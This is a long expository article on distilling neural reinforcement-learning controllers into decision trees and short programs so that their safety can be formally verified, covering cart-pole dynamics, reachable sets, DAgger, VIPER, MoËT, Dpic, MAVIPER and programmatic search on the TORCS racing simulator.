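# Distilling neural control policies into decision trees and programs that can be verified

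## Neural controllers, closed loops and why simpler policies are easier to verify

A controller is a rule that reads the state of a physical system and picks the next action, such as how hard to brake or which way to tilt a rotor. Engineers traditionally derive these rules from equations. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error, adjusting a neural network until its actions earn a high score in simulation. The resulting networks often perform very well, but it is hard to prove anything about them because their behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights that no engineer chose.

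One way around the problem is to train a simpler policy, such as a small decision tree or a few lines of code, to imitate the network, and then prove properties of that policy. This training is called distillation, and the network that supplies the examples is called the teacher or, in some papers, the oracle. How much safety this provides depends on exactly what the proof covers.

### The cart-pole system

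In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, its velocity v, the pole's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. Each action is one push of fixed force. In the *Cart Pole* version from Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated tasks, the simulator draws all four starting numbers at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the episode stops after 500 steps (200 in the older version).

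The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, s′ = f(s, a). In algorithmsbooks' *Cart-Pole*, the position grows by vΔt and the angle by ωΔt over a time step Δt, while v and ω change by their accelerations times Δt. Those accelerations depend on the push and on sines and cosines of θ, which makes the system non-linear. OCaml's *package fehu*, a port of the Gymnasium task, lists the usual constants: a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and length 1, a force of 10 and a time step of 0.02 seconds. With these constants, one push to the right from rest, with the pole upright, changes v to about 0.20 and ω to about −0.29 radians per second but leaves the position and angle unchanged. The pole starts to lean only on the next step. Delays like this are a large part of why safety is difficult. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair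 of Learned Controllers*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit anything but is already moving too fast for the brakes to help.

A controller, or policy π, is a function from states to actions. A neural policy uses a trained neural network to compute that function. Substituting the policy into the dynamics f gives the closed loop, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes as a single map g(s) = f(s, π(s)). Applying g repeatedly from a given start state produces every later state.

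The return is the total reward of one episode, so on cart-pole it is roughly the number of steps before failure. Some definitions, such as the one in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reduce later rewards by a discount factor. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking an action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. If the pole is leaning badly and only one of the two pushes can save it, their Q-values differ widely. When the pole is in little danger of falling, the Q-values are nearly equal because the choice hardly matters.

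### What there is to prove

A high return is weak evidence of safety, even on cart-pole, where the reward counts only safe steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined a decision tree with a near-maximal average return and found 12 states, among 100 million random start states, from which it fails within 200 steps. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a more than 99.9% chance of missing all such states.

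A proof has to cover all the start states at once. The properties that people try to prove are mostly these:

| Property | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety for n steps | From every permitted start state, the system stays in the safe set up to step n | The pole stays within 12 degrees and the cart within 2.4 units for 200 steps |
| Safety for ever | The same, with no limit on the number of steps | The pole never falls |
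| Reaching a goal | From every permitted start state, the system enters the goal set by step n | A car rocks its way out of a valley and reaches the hilltop within 200 steps |
| Stability | From every state in some region around a target, the system converges to the target | The pole comes to rest upright |
| Robustness | The policy gives the same action for every state within a distance ε of a given state | A small sensor error does not flip the push from left to right |

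The number of steps checked, n, matters a great deal. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves a cart-pole tree safe for ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at 0.02 seconds a step. The tree with the 12 bad start states also passes a ten-step check.

Both kinds of safety proof rest on the reachable set, the set of all states that the closed loop can enter from the permitted start states. For a bounded proof, it is enough to compute this set step by step up to n and check that it contains no unsafe state. Proving safety for all time usually requires an inductive invariant, because nobody can compute infinitely many steps. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) defines an inductive invariant as a set of states that meets three conditions: it contains every start state, it contains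 no unsafe state, and one step of the closed loop from any state in the set ends in the set. The system therefore never leaves the set. An invariant is often much smaller than the set of safe states, because a safe state can still lead to an unsafe one.

A controller can keep a pole balanced without being stable. Bastani and colleagues had a network and a tree that both balanced the pole with a perfect return, but neither was stable. To prove stability, one typically looks for a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else nearby, and falls at every step.

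Robustness is the only one of the five properties that concerns the policy alone, so one can check it without knowing how the system moves. It is also the weakest safety guarantee of the five. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

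Proving any of the other properties requires a model of the dynamics, and the proof applies to that model. For the ten-step result, Bastani and colleagues replaced the cart-pole equations with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. For stability, they used a polynomial approximation. A more careful method replaces f with an enclosure that contains every next state the real equations allow, so the proof also holds for those equations. Without a model, as with the Atari game Pong in Bastani and colleagues' paper, robustness is about the only property left to prove. They think this is acceptable in practice because models exist for most real robots. Zhu and colleagues suggest inferring unknown dynamics from experiments, though the proof can then be no better than the inferred model.

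### Why a network makes the proof hard

Many control networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged (on) and output zero otherwise (off). For any fixed on-off pattern of the units, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The whole network is therefore a piecewise-affine map, which divides the state space into polyhedral regions and applies a different linear formula in each. A single layer of 64 units over the four cart-pole variables can produce up to 679,121 regions.

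That number would be manageable if the network ran only once. In a closed loop, though, the dynamics spread the states in one region over several regions at the next step, and each of those pieces spreads again. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, for linear dynamics, an exact description of the reachable set gains one on-off variable per ReLU unit per step, so the 64-unit network has 640 of them after ten steps. The description grows slowly, but checking whether it includes an unsafe state requires searching through combinations of these variables. Most combinations turn out to be impossible, but the search still has to rule them out.

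*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that checking what a ReLU network can output on a given set of inputs is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. When the dynamics are non-linear, verifying the closed loop is undecidable, which means no algorithm can do it in every case. The undecidability comes from the physical system and holds for any controller, so a simpler policy will not remove it.

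Practical tools give up exactness and enclose the possible states in a simple shape, such as a box, which they push through the network and the dynamics. Suppose the true set of states is a thin diagonal sliver. The smallest box around it contains many states that the system never enters. The next step carries those states forward with the real ones, so the next box has to be larger still. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly this "wrapping effect" compounds when a tool handles the network and the dynamics one after the other. After enough steps, the enclosure may overlap the unsafe region even if the real system never comes near it, so a failed proof does not show that the controller is unsafe.

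### What a small tree changes

A decision tree chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests, ending at a leaf that holds the action. In an axis-aligned tree, each test compares one state variable with a threshold. The smallest tree with a test has three nodes, one for the test and two for the leaves. For example, such a tree might push right if ω is above zero and left otherwise.

The start states of cart-pole fill a box, with every variable between −0.05 and 0.05, and the test cuts that box in half. In the half with positive ω, the policy always pushes right, which lowers ω by between 0.277 and 0.308, depending on the angle. After one step, ω is between about −0.31 and −0.23 throughout this half, which is entirely below the threshold, so the policy pushes left. That brings ω back to between about −0.03 and 0.08, and since this range includes zero, the test cuts the box in two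 again. The other half of the start box behaves as a mirror image. The computation therefore follows every possible start state for two steps with two boxes and enters the third step with four.

The analysis never had to estimate what the controller does. The action is a known constant within each box, and an axis-aligned threshold cuts a box into two smaller boxes without error. All the approximation comes from the dynamics.

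Such tiny trees can be good controllers. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER, an algorithm that extracts trees by imitation, to obtain a three-node tree that earned a perfect return on a version of cart-pole in which the cart also has to move right. They wrote the ten-step safety property as a logical formula and used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of numbers can satisfy such a formula, to look for a start state that leads to a fall. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that there is none.

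They also compared how long it took to verify the robustness of a tree and a network in Pong. Verifying a 769-node tree took just under three seconds per state. Reluplex, at the time a leading verifier for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved since. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents one that handled 10 of 12 closed-loop competition problems.

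A tree with L leaves can still produce up to L^k boxes over k steps. With two leaves, that is at most 1,024 boxes after ten steps, which a computer can handle easily, but the bound after 200 steps is more than 10^60. Many of the boxes coincide or lie inside one another, and König and colleagues discard the redundant ones. Even so, their verifier ran out of memory before step 200 in most of its cart-pole runs. Trees do have an advantage, but it depends on the tree being small and the horizon moderate.

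Some richer policy classes keep part of this advantage. An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of variables, such as whether 3θ + ω is above zero, so its leaves cover polyhedra with slanted sides and its tests no longer cut boxes into smaller boxes. An axis-aligned tree would need a long staircase of thresholds to approximate one such test. Leaves can also hold linear functions of the state instead of constants, which suits systems where the force can vary continuously. A programmatic policy is a short program in a restricted language. For a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright, Zhu and colleagues distilled a network into one line that returns −12.05 times the angle minus 5.87 times the angular velocity.

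### Three uses of a distilled controller

The most direct use of a distilled controller is to deploy it in place of the network. The proof then covers the deployed controller, up to the accuracy of the model of the controlled system. Performance may suffer, however. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The loss is small, but the tree has 9,757 nodes, and they report no proof about it.

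Others keep the network as the controller and treat the proof about the tree as evidence about the network. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) do this for teams of agents that send each other messages. They distil the networks into trees, verify the trees, and then run the original networks in simulation, where the results deviate from the verified properties by less than 0.6 percentage points. This agreement is only statistical, and Zhu and colleagues state that a safety proof for the program does not automatically carry over to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not capture.

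The program can run beside the network as a guard, usually called a shield. The network controls the system as long as its proposed action leads to a state inside the program's inductive invariant. Otherwise, the guard substitutes the program's action, which is proven to keep the system inside the invariant, so the network itself doesn't have to be verified. In pendulum simulations of this arrangement, the guard never had to step in. The arrangement needs the model of the dynamics at run time as well as for the proof, because the guard has to compute where each proposed action would lead before it takes effect.

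## Extracting a decision tree by imitation

The most direct way to turn a network into a tree is behaviour cloning, which runs the network, records the state and action at every step, and fits a tree to the recordings. It often fails because the recordings contain only states that the network reaches. A good cart-pole network rarely lets the pole lean far, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover when it does. Sooner or later the tree makes a small mistake, the pole leans further than it did in any recording, and the tree's next action is close to arbitrary.

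Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much the student's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, an episode lasts T steps, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. The chance of a mistake during the episode is then at most Tε, and one mistake can add up to T to the total cost, so the student can cost up to T²ε more than the teacher. With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 40, whereas mistakes that did not compound would add 0.2. Mistakes do grow quadratically in an example they cite, where a predictor reads its own previous output, and the same values of T and ε give about 18 mistakes per episode.

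More recordings don't help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a racing kart from a human's laps. Adding laps didn't reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the student never saw what to do right next to one and sometimes got stuck there.

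### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The teacher controls the system only in the first round. In each later round, the current student controls it, and the teacher labels each state reached with the action it would have taken there. The learning algorithm then fits a new student to these state-action pairs and all the earlier ones. After the last round, the student that performs best in validation is kept. On the kart track, with one lap per round, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The method needs a teacher that can label any state on request, which is tedious for a human but easy for a network.

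DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the future cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Given enough rounds, at least one of the students has a total cost no higher than the teacher's plus uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best available policy on the states from all the rounds. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If one wrong push drops the pole, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

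### The VIPER algorithm

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although most of them are harmless. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to concentrate on the states where the choice matters, using the teacher's Q-function to find them. It works as follows:

1. Run the current tree for M episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action.
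3. Add the labelled states to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each state s with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
5. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
6. After N rounds, test all N trees and keep the best.

V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s, so the weight is the return lost by taking the worst action there once. If two states are equally common before weighting, and the loss is 30 points in one and half a point in the other, the first appears 60 times as often in the training set.

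CART (classification and regression trees) is a standard algorithm from 1984 that builds a tree from the top down. At each node it tries every variable and threshold and keeps the test that best separates the actions. A common measure of separation is the Gini index, 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share at the node and a lower score means better separation. A node with 50 left pushes and 50 right pushes scores 0.5. If a test divides them into groups of 40 to 10 and 10 to 40, each group scores 0.32. CART never revises an earlier test, so it is fast but can miss the best tree of a given size.

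Many teachers have no Q-function. Policy-gradient methods, for example, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. If the teacher gives one push a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001, the weight is about 6.9, and if both have 0.5, it is zero. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores before it turns them into probabilities. With two actions, this gives the same weight, but with more, it compares the best action with the runner-up instead of the worst. Both weights measure how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which may not match how much the choice affects the return.

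### An example with numbers

Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial task to show why counting disagreements can mislead. With parameters k = 9, T = 30 and α = 0.5, the task is a corridor of 19 states numbered from −9 to 9. The agent starts at 0 and has 30 steps. From state −8 it can step down to a goal worth 30 points. The right end, state 9, is worth 30 − α = 29.5 points, and the left end is worth nothing. The teacher walks left to −8 and steps down to the goal.

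Suppose the student can only be one of two policies, "always left" or "always right". "Always left" makes the same choice as the teacher in nine of the ten states it visits. It differs only at −8, where it walks past the goal into the dead end and earns nothing. "Always right" differs from the teacher in nine of its ten states and earns 29.5. A method that minimises disagreements would choose "always left".

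Scoring each action by the return it gives up, V(s) − Q(s, a), reverses the ranking. Walking right from state 0 loses nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the goal in time. That remains true up to state 8, from which the detour would bring the total to 25 steps. Only the last step, into state 9, loses any return, and it loses 0.5. The single error of "always left" loses 30. Bastani and colleagues prove that in any task these losses, added up along the student's own path, equal the student's total loss of return relative to the teacher.

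VIPER's resampling weight is cruder than this charge because it depends on the worst action in a state, regardless of which action the tree would take. In the corridor example, an unavailable action ends the episode with no reward, and stepping down is unavailable almost everywhere. The weight is therefore 30 in every state from −8 to 8, and the weighted error count again favours "always left". Excluding unavailable actions when finding the worst one restores the right ranking. In general, though, a state with one very bad action will get a high weight even if no reasonable tree would choose that action.

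### What the theorem covers

Write J for a policy's cost, meaning its expected return with the sign reversed. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + lower-order terms,

where ε is the training error with each mistake multiplied by its state's weight. DAgger's bound has uTε instead, with an unweighted ε. The factor u has moved inside the error, so the new bound is better only when the student's mistakes fall in states with low weights.

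If a student disagrees with its teacher in 1% of states on a 200-step task, and the worst mistake loses all 200 points, DAgger's bound on the loss is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is more than an episode is worth. The new bound is only 2 if the worst action loses one point in every state where they disagree, but it is also 400 if the worst action loses 200 points in all of those states.

The theorem does not cover the trees that VIPER trains. Its proof relies on DAgger's analysis, which needs a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, as it is for some linear classifiers. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no known tree-learning algorithm meets the proof's requirements. They prove the bound for a more general method, Q-DAgger, and VIPER is a heuristic version of it. Even for Q-DAgger, the required number of rounds grows with the square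 of the product of T and the largest weight. That square is 1.6 billion in the 200-step task, before constants and logarithmic factors, while on Pong they ran VIPER for 80 rounds.

This means there is no guarantee of finding a good tree. It doesn't weaken a safety proof about a finished tree, because such a proof doesn't depend on how the tree was found.

### How small the trees are

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on a version of Atari Pong in which the controller reads seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, instead of pixels. A game's score runs from −21 to 21, and the teacher always scored 21. They trained trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest that reached each score:

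| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods need a much larger tree to gain the last point. Larger trees also take longer to verify. The robustness check took under three seconds per state on the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the large DAgger tree. On cart-pole, VIPER needed only three nodes.

Later comparisons cast doubt on how much of VIPER's advantage comes from the weighting. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, ran both methods on the original Atari Pong and found that trees of the same size scored about the same on average. They suggest that the weights may help only when the teacher's Q-values are accurate, or that the difference from the original result may come from their own trees, which had slanted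 tests and a limit on leaves instead of depth. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that on cart-pole, with ordinary axis-aligned trees of depth 5, VIPER averaged 457 out of 500 and a DAgger-style method 446. At depth 8, the averages were 480 and 476. The tenfold saving on Pong has thus not carried over to other games, and most of VIPER's benefit probably comes from the part it shares with DAgger.

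VIPER's trees are also not the best possible for their size, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that a small tree uses its few nodes to copy a complicated teacher when a simpler policy might do as well. In the corridor, for example, always moving right is a good policy even though it imitates the teacher very poorly.

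### Slanted boundaries

Some simple policies take many axis-aligned tests to express. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019), in *MoËT*, give the example of a square grid where the best action is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. A VIPER tree follows the diagonal with a staircase of thresholds, and grows from 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid to 21 on a 10 × 10 grid. MoËT, a "mixture of expert trees", needs one slanted line at every size.

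A MoËT policy consists of several small trees and a gate that assigns each tree a probability in each state. The gate computes these probabilities from one weighted sum of the state variables per tree. Training starts from a random gate and repeats three steps. It first divides responsibility for each training state among the trees, giving more to trees that have a high gate probability and predict the teacher's action well. It then refits each tree, weighting each state in the Gini index by that tree's responsibility for it. Finally, it adjusts the gate to bring its probabilities closer to the new responsibilities.

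For verification, Vasic and colleagues use a version in which the tree with the largest weighted sum makes the whole decision. This removes the exponentials in the gate's probabilities and leaves only linear comparisons, which SMT solvers handle well. On cart-pole, the result was a single rule that pushes right if 2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64θ + 25.33ω is above −1 and left otherwise. It agreed with the network more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6. Proving the ten-step safety property took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight.

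On a simulated lunar lander, the best MoËT policy scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, both above the teacher's 191. Both student scores are inflated because each is the best of many training runs, but MoËT mostly stayed ahead when Vasic and colleagues retested the selected policies. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) still judged in *MAVIPER* that the improvement over VIPER was too small to justify the more complicated policy.

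Kohler and colleagues get slanted tests with less computation. They add the difference between every pair of state variables to the data as a new variable and run CART as usual. In Pong, a single test can then compare the player's current position with the previous one. With p variables, fitting a tree takes about p + 1 times as much computation, and on games with many variables the method ran out of memory until they removed the ones that never change. Their 64-node trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games, and extraction took a few minutes on a laptop processor. Axis-aligned trees of similar size did far worse than the teachers. This doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues' perfect Pong tree, which was much larger, at 769 nodes.

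### Scoring every action

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) improves on VIPER's crude weights. Its method, Dpic, gives the tree-fitting algorithm the advantage of every action in every state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and the algorithm chooses tests that lead to leaves with a high total advantage. In the corridor, going right from state 0 has an advantage of 0 and trying to step down has an advantage of −30, so the algorithm can distinguish a harmless disagreement with the neural policy from a disastrous one.

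Dpic needs only the teacher's recordings, which is useful when running a half-trained student would be slow or dangerous. But it assumes that the tree visits roughly the same states as the teacher, and a very small tree may not. On cart-pole, a tree limited to a size of 3 scored 17.8 out of 200. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher, which raised that score to 175.7, the same as behaviour cloning. At a size of 7, the penalised version scored 194.0, against 167.8 for behaviour cloning and 181.2 for VIPER restricted to the teacher's recordings.

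Across three tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic had the highest average return in 15 of the 18 cases. The comparison somewhat favors Dpic, because the researchers chose the strength of its penalty by looking at the returns. The gap was much wider on Pong, where VIPER without student episodes scored −7.6 and Dpic scored 21.0. Dpic's trees also visited states more like the teacher's than standard VIPER's did, which matters if a tree is to be used as evidence about the network. The distance between the tree's and the teacher's state distributions was 0.09 for Dpic and 0.34 for standard VIPER.

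### Several agents

When several agents work together, separate decision trees can each imitate their agent's network well but still perform poorly as a team. Milani and colleagues first tried running VIPER separately for each agent while the other agents still used their networks. Each tree then learns to cooperate with teammates that are better than the trees it will later work with.

The second algorithm, MAVIPER, trains the trees together. All the trees act during data collection, and the algorithm grows them in turn, one level at a time. Before choosing each test, it estimates what the other trees would do once finished and discards training states where too few of them would act correctly, because an agent's good move helps little if its partners act badly. It also changes the resampling weight to how much value an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the other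 agents' possible actions.

They tested this on a game in which two defenders have to cover two targets while an opponent tries to find out which one is real. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders had a success rate 0.44 higher than the separately trained ones, averaged over a range of opponents. Judging from the trees, this may be because MAVIPER's defenders mostly based their decisions on one target each, while both separately trained defenders concentrated on the real target and left the other uncovered.

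But joint training is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduces HYDRAVIPER, a faster algorithm that coordinates the trees through their training data. It averages the teachers' Q-functions over a team and uses the result to draw one training set for all its members, so it can fit each tree separately again. It also runs fewer test episodes on trees that are clearly bad. In a task where three agents must cover three targets, HYDRAVIPER took 206 seconds, compared with 21,189 for MAVIPER, and incurred practically the same penalty (144.5 against 144.4). The neural networks did better than both, with a penalty of 122.7. But on a simulated stretch of seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees left shorter queues than the network they imitated (19.8 against 23.0).

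### Recent practice

Some recent work does not use these refinements. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025), a team that includes Bosch engineers distils a gear-shifting network into a tree of limited depth and converts the tree into a look-up table. Car makers already use such tables, and the safety standard for automotive software makes no provision for neural networks. The controller reads only vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator position, so the team samples the network's decisions across the state space. With three variables, the samples can cover that space well enough that drift is much less of a concern.

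That is not possible with many variables. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal extract for communicating agents read 50 features each. They fit the trees with CART to a fixed set of 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, without letting the trees act during training. The resulting trees have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. They measure fidelity as the share of 20,000 further pairs on which tree and network agree. If those pairs come from the network's own episodes, a high share is weak evidence that the trees match the network in states that only the trees would reach.

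*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a more direct measure. It judges a depth-7 tree mainly by whether it maintains balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes of a balancing task, though it also records how closely the tree matches the teacher's torque. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also tracks task performance, but while pruning a finished tree. It removes branches step by step, merges subtrees that have become redundant, and compares successive trees to see which cuts change the policy's decisions. The pruning is meant to make the tree easier to read, but a tree with fewer leaves also gives a verifier fewer cases to check.

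## Searching for a program that imitates the network

VIPER's trees use only the current state, and each leaf returns a fixed action. A program can also do arithmetic and use earlier sensor readings, so a few lines of code can express a controller that would require a very large tree. Finding such a program is harder than fitting a tree. CART can measure how much each new test helps, but an incomplete program usually does nothing useful, and the number of possible programs multiplies with every added symbol.

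*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained network to guide the search. Its policies are written in a small language with constants, basic operations such as addition and comparison, and two functions that read a sensor's history. "Peek" returns a single reading, such as the latest or the one before it, and "fold" combines several, for example by adding them up. Histories grow as an episode goes on, so fold covers only a fixed number of recent readings (five in the racing experiments).

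Even this language allows far too many programs, so the user supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. For a racing car, the sketch allows either a single PID controller or several, with if-then-else conditions on the current sensor readings to choose between them. The search has to find the conditions, the sensors and all the constants. The sketch contains a lot of prior knowledge, since someone had to know that PID controllers suit the task.

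### A driving program built from PID controllers

A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller moves a measured quantity towards a target by adding three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, which is the target minus the reading. The integral term adds up recent errors, so a small error that persists gets a stronger response. The derivative term depends on how fast the reading is changing and slows the approach to prevent overshooting.

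In ordinary notation, this is the acceleration program that Verma and colleagues' method found for Aalborg, a track in the racing simulator TORCS:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                          target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM)
             + 0.01 × (sum of target − RPM over the last 5 readings)
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
```

RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line. The program aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors.

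Suppose the target is 0.44 and the engine speed is steady at 0.42. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.08, and the other terms are close to zero, so the car accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the derivative term is 48.79 × −0.01, or about −0.49. This outweighs the proportional term, so the car stops accelerating before the engine reaches its target. The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller that pulls TrackPos towards zero.

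### Neurally Directed Program Search

The search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy by reinforcement learning. Let it drive one lap, and record the sensor histories and its actions.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch and tune their constants to match the recorded actions. Run the closest matches in the simulator and start from the one with the highest return.
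3. Let the current program drive a lap. Label each situation it reaches with the action the network would have taken, and add these examples to the collection.
4. Generate a neighbourhood of similar programs. To do this, replace the current program's constants with unknown parameters, delete some of its sub-expressions, and fill the gaps using the rules of the sketch, shorter expressions first.
5. Tune the parameters of each neighbour to minimise its distance to the network, Σ‖e(h) − N(h)‖. Here e(h) and N(h) are the actions of the program and the network after history h, and the sum runs over all the histories in the collection. Keep the closest neighbour.
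6. Measure its return. If this is higher than the previous program's, go back to step 3. Otherwise, stop and output the previous program.

Step 3 comes from DAgger. Unlike DAgger, NDPS uses imitation as a way to find a program with a high return. It selects the next program by its distance to the network, but uses the return to determine whether to continue the search.

For step 5, Verma and colleagues mostly use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model of how the distance depends on the parameters and uses it to choose the next values to try. When the controller has only two or three possible actions, they get better results from a solver that looks for parameters that make the program match the network on as many histories as possible. On cart-pole, the solver's programs averaged 183 out of 200, compared with 143 for Bayesian optimisation and 198 for the network. One of the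 cart-pole programs pushes left if the sum of the recent cart positions is greater than the pole's angular velocity, and right otherwise.

Searching directly for programs with a high return is hard because the return can change abruptly when a constant changes slightly. For example, a car that just makes it round the first bend may complete the lap, while one that steers a little less crashes and earns almost nothing. A whole lap also yields only one number, which isn't enough to identify the faulty part of the program. Measuring how far the program's actions are from the network's gives feedback on every recorded history without another lap.

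### Results on the race track

Verma and colleagues ran NDPS on an easy track, CG-Speedway-1, and a harder one, Aalborg. They also tried leaving out each main component in turn, with a limit of twelve hours per search. The lap times, in minutes and seconds, are averages over a three-lap race:

| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
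| NDPS without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Direct search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | no complete lap |
| NDPS without the program's own histories | no complete lap | no complete lap |
| NDPS without a sketch | no complete lap | no complete lap |

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easy track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The if-then-else conditions contribute little, but the sketch and the program's own histories are essential. Without those histories, the search fails for the same reason that behaviour cloning does.

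The program also drove more smoothly than the network. The standard deviation of its steering actions was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1 and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. It was less affected by faulty sensors too. When the engine-speed and position sensors failed at random half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easy track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

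The network crashed on each of four tracks that neither policy had seen in training, while the program completed all four. Since the program was imitating this network, it must have succeeded because of the ways it differed from the network. Its success is therefore not evidence that the network is safe on those tracks. Verma and colleagues attribute the program's success to the sketch, which rules out erratic policies.

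### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Results like these led to a common claim that programs generalise better than networks to situations outside their training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the TORCS program did well on new tracks simply because it drove more slowly. They retrained the network with a more cautious reward, which halves the credit for speed along the track and leaves the penalties for drifting sideways unchanged. The table compares the lap times, with the share of cautious networks that completed each unseen track in brackets:

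| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

So networks can generalise on this benchmark too, but less reliably than it appears from the table, whose percentages cover only the networks that learned to complete their training track (13 of 30 on the easy track and 4 of 15 on Aalborg). Low speed can't be the whole explanation either, because the cautious networks trained on Aalborg were faster than the program there and still completed both unseen tracks.

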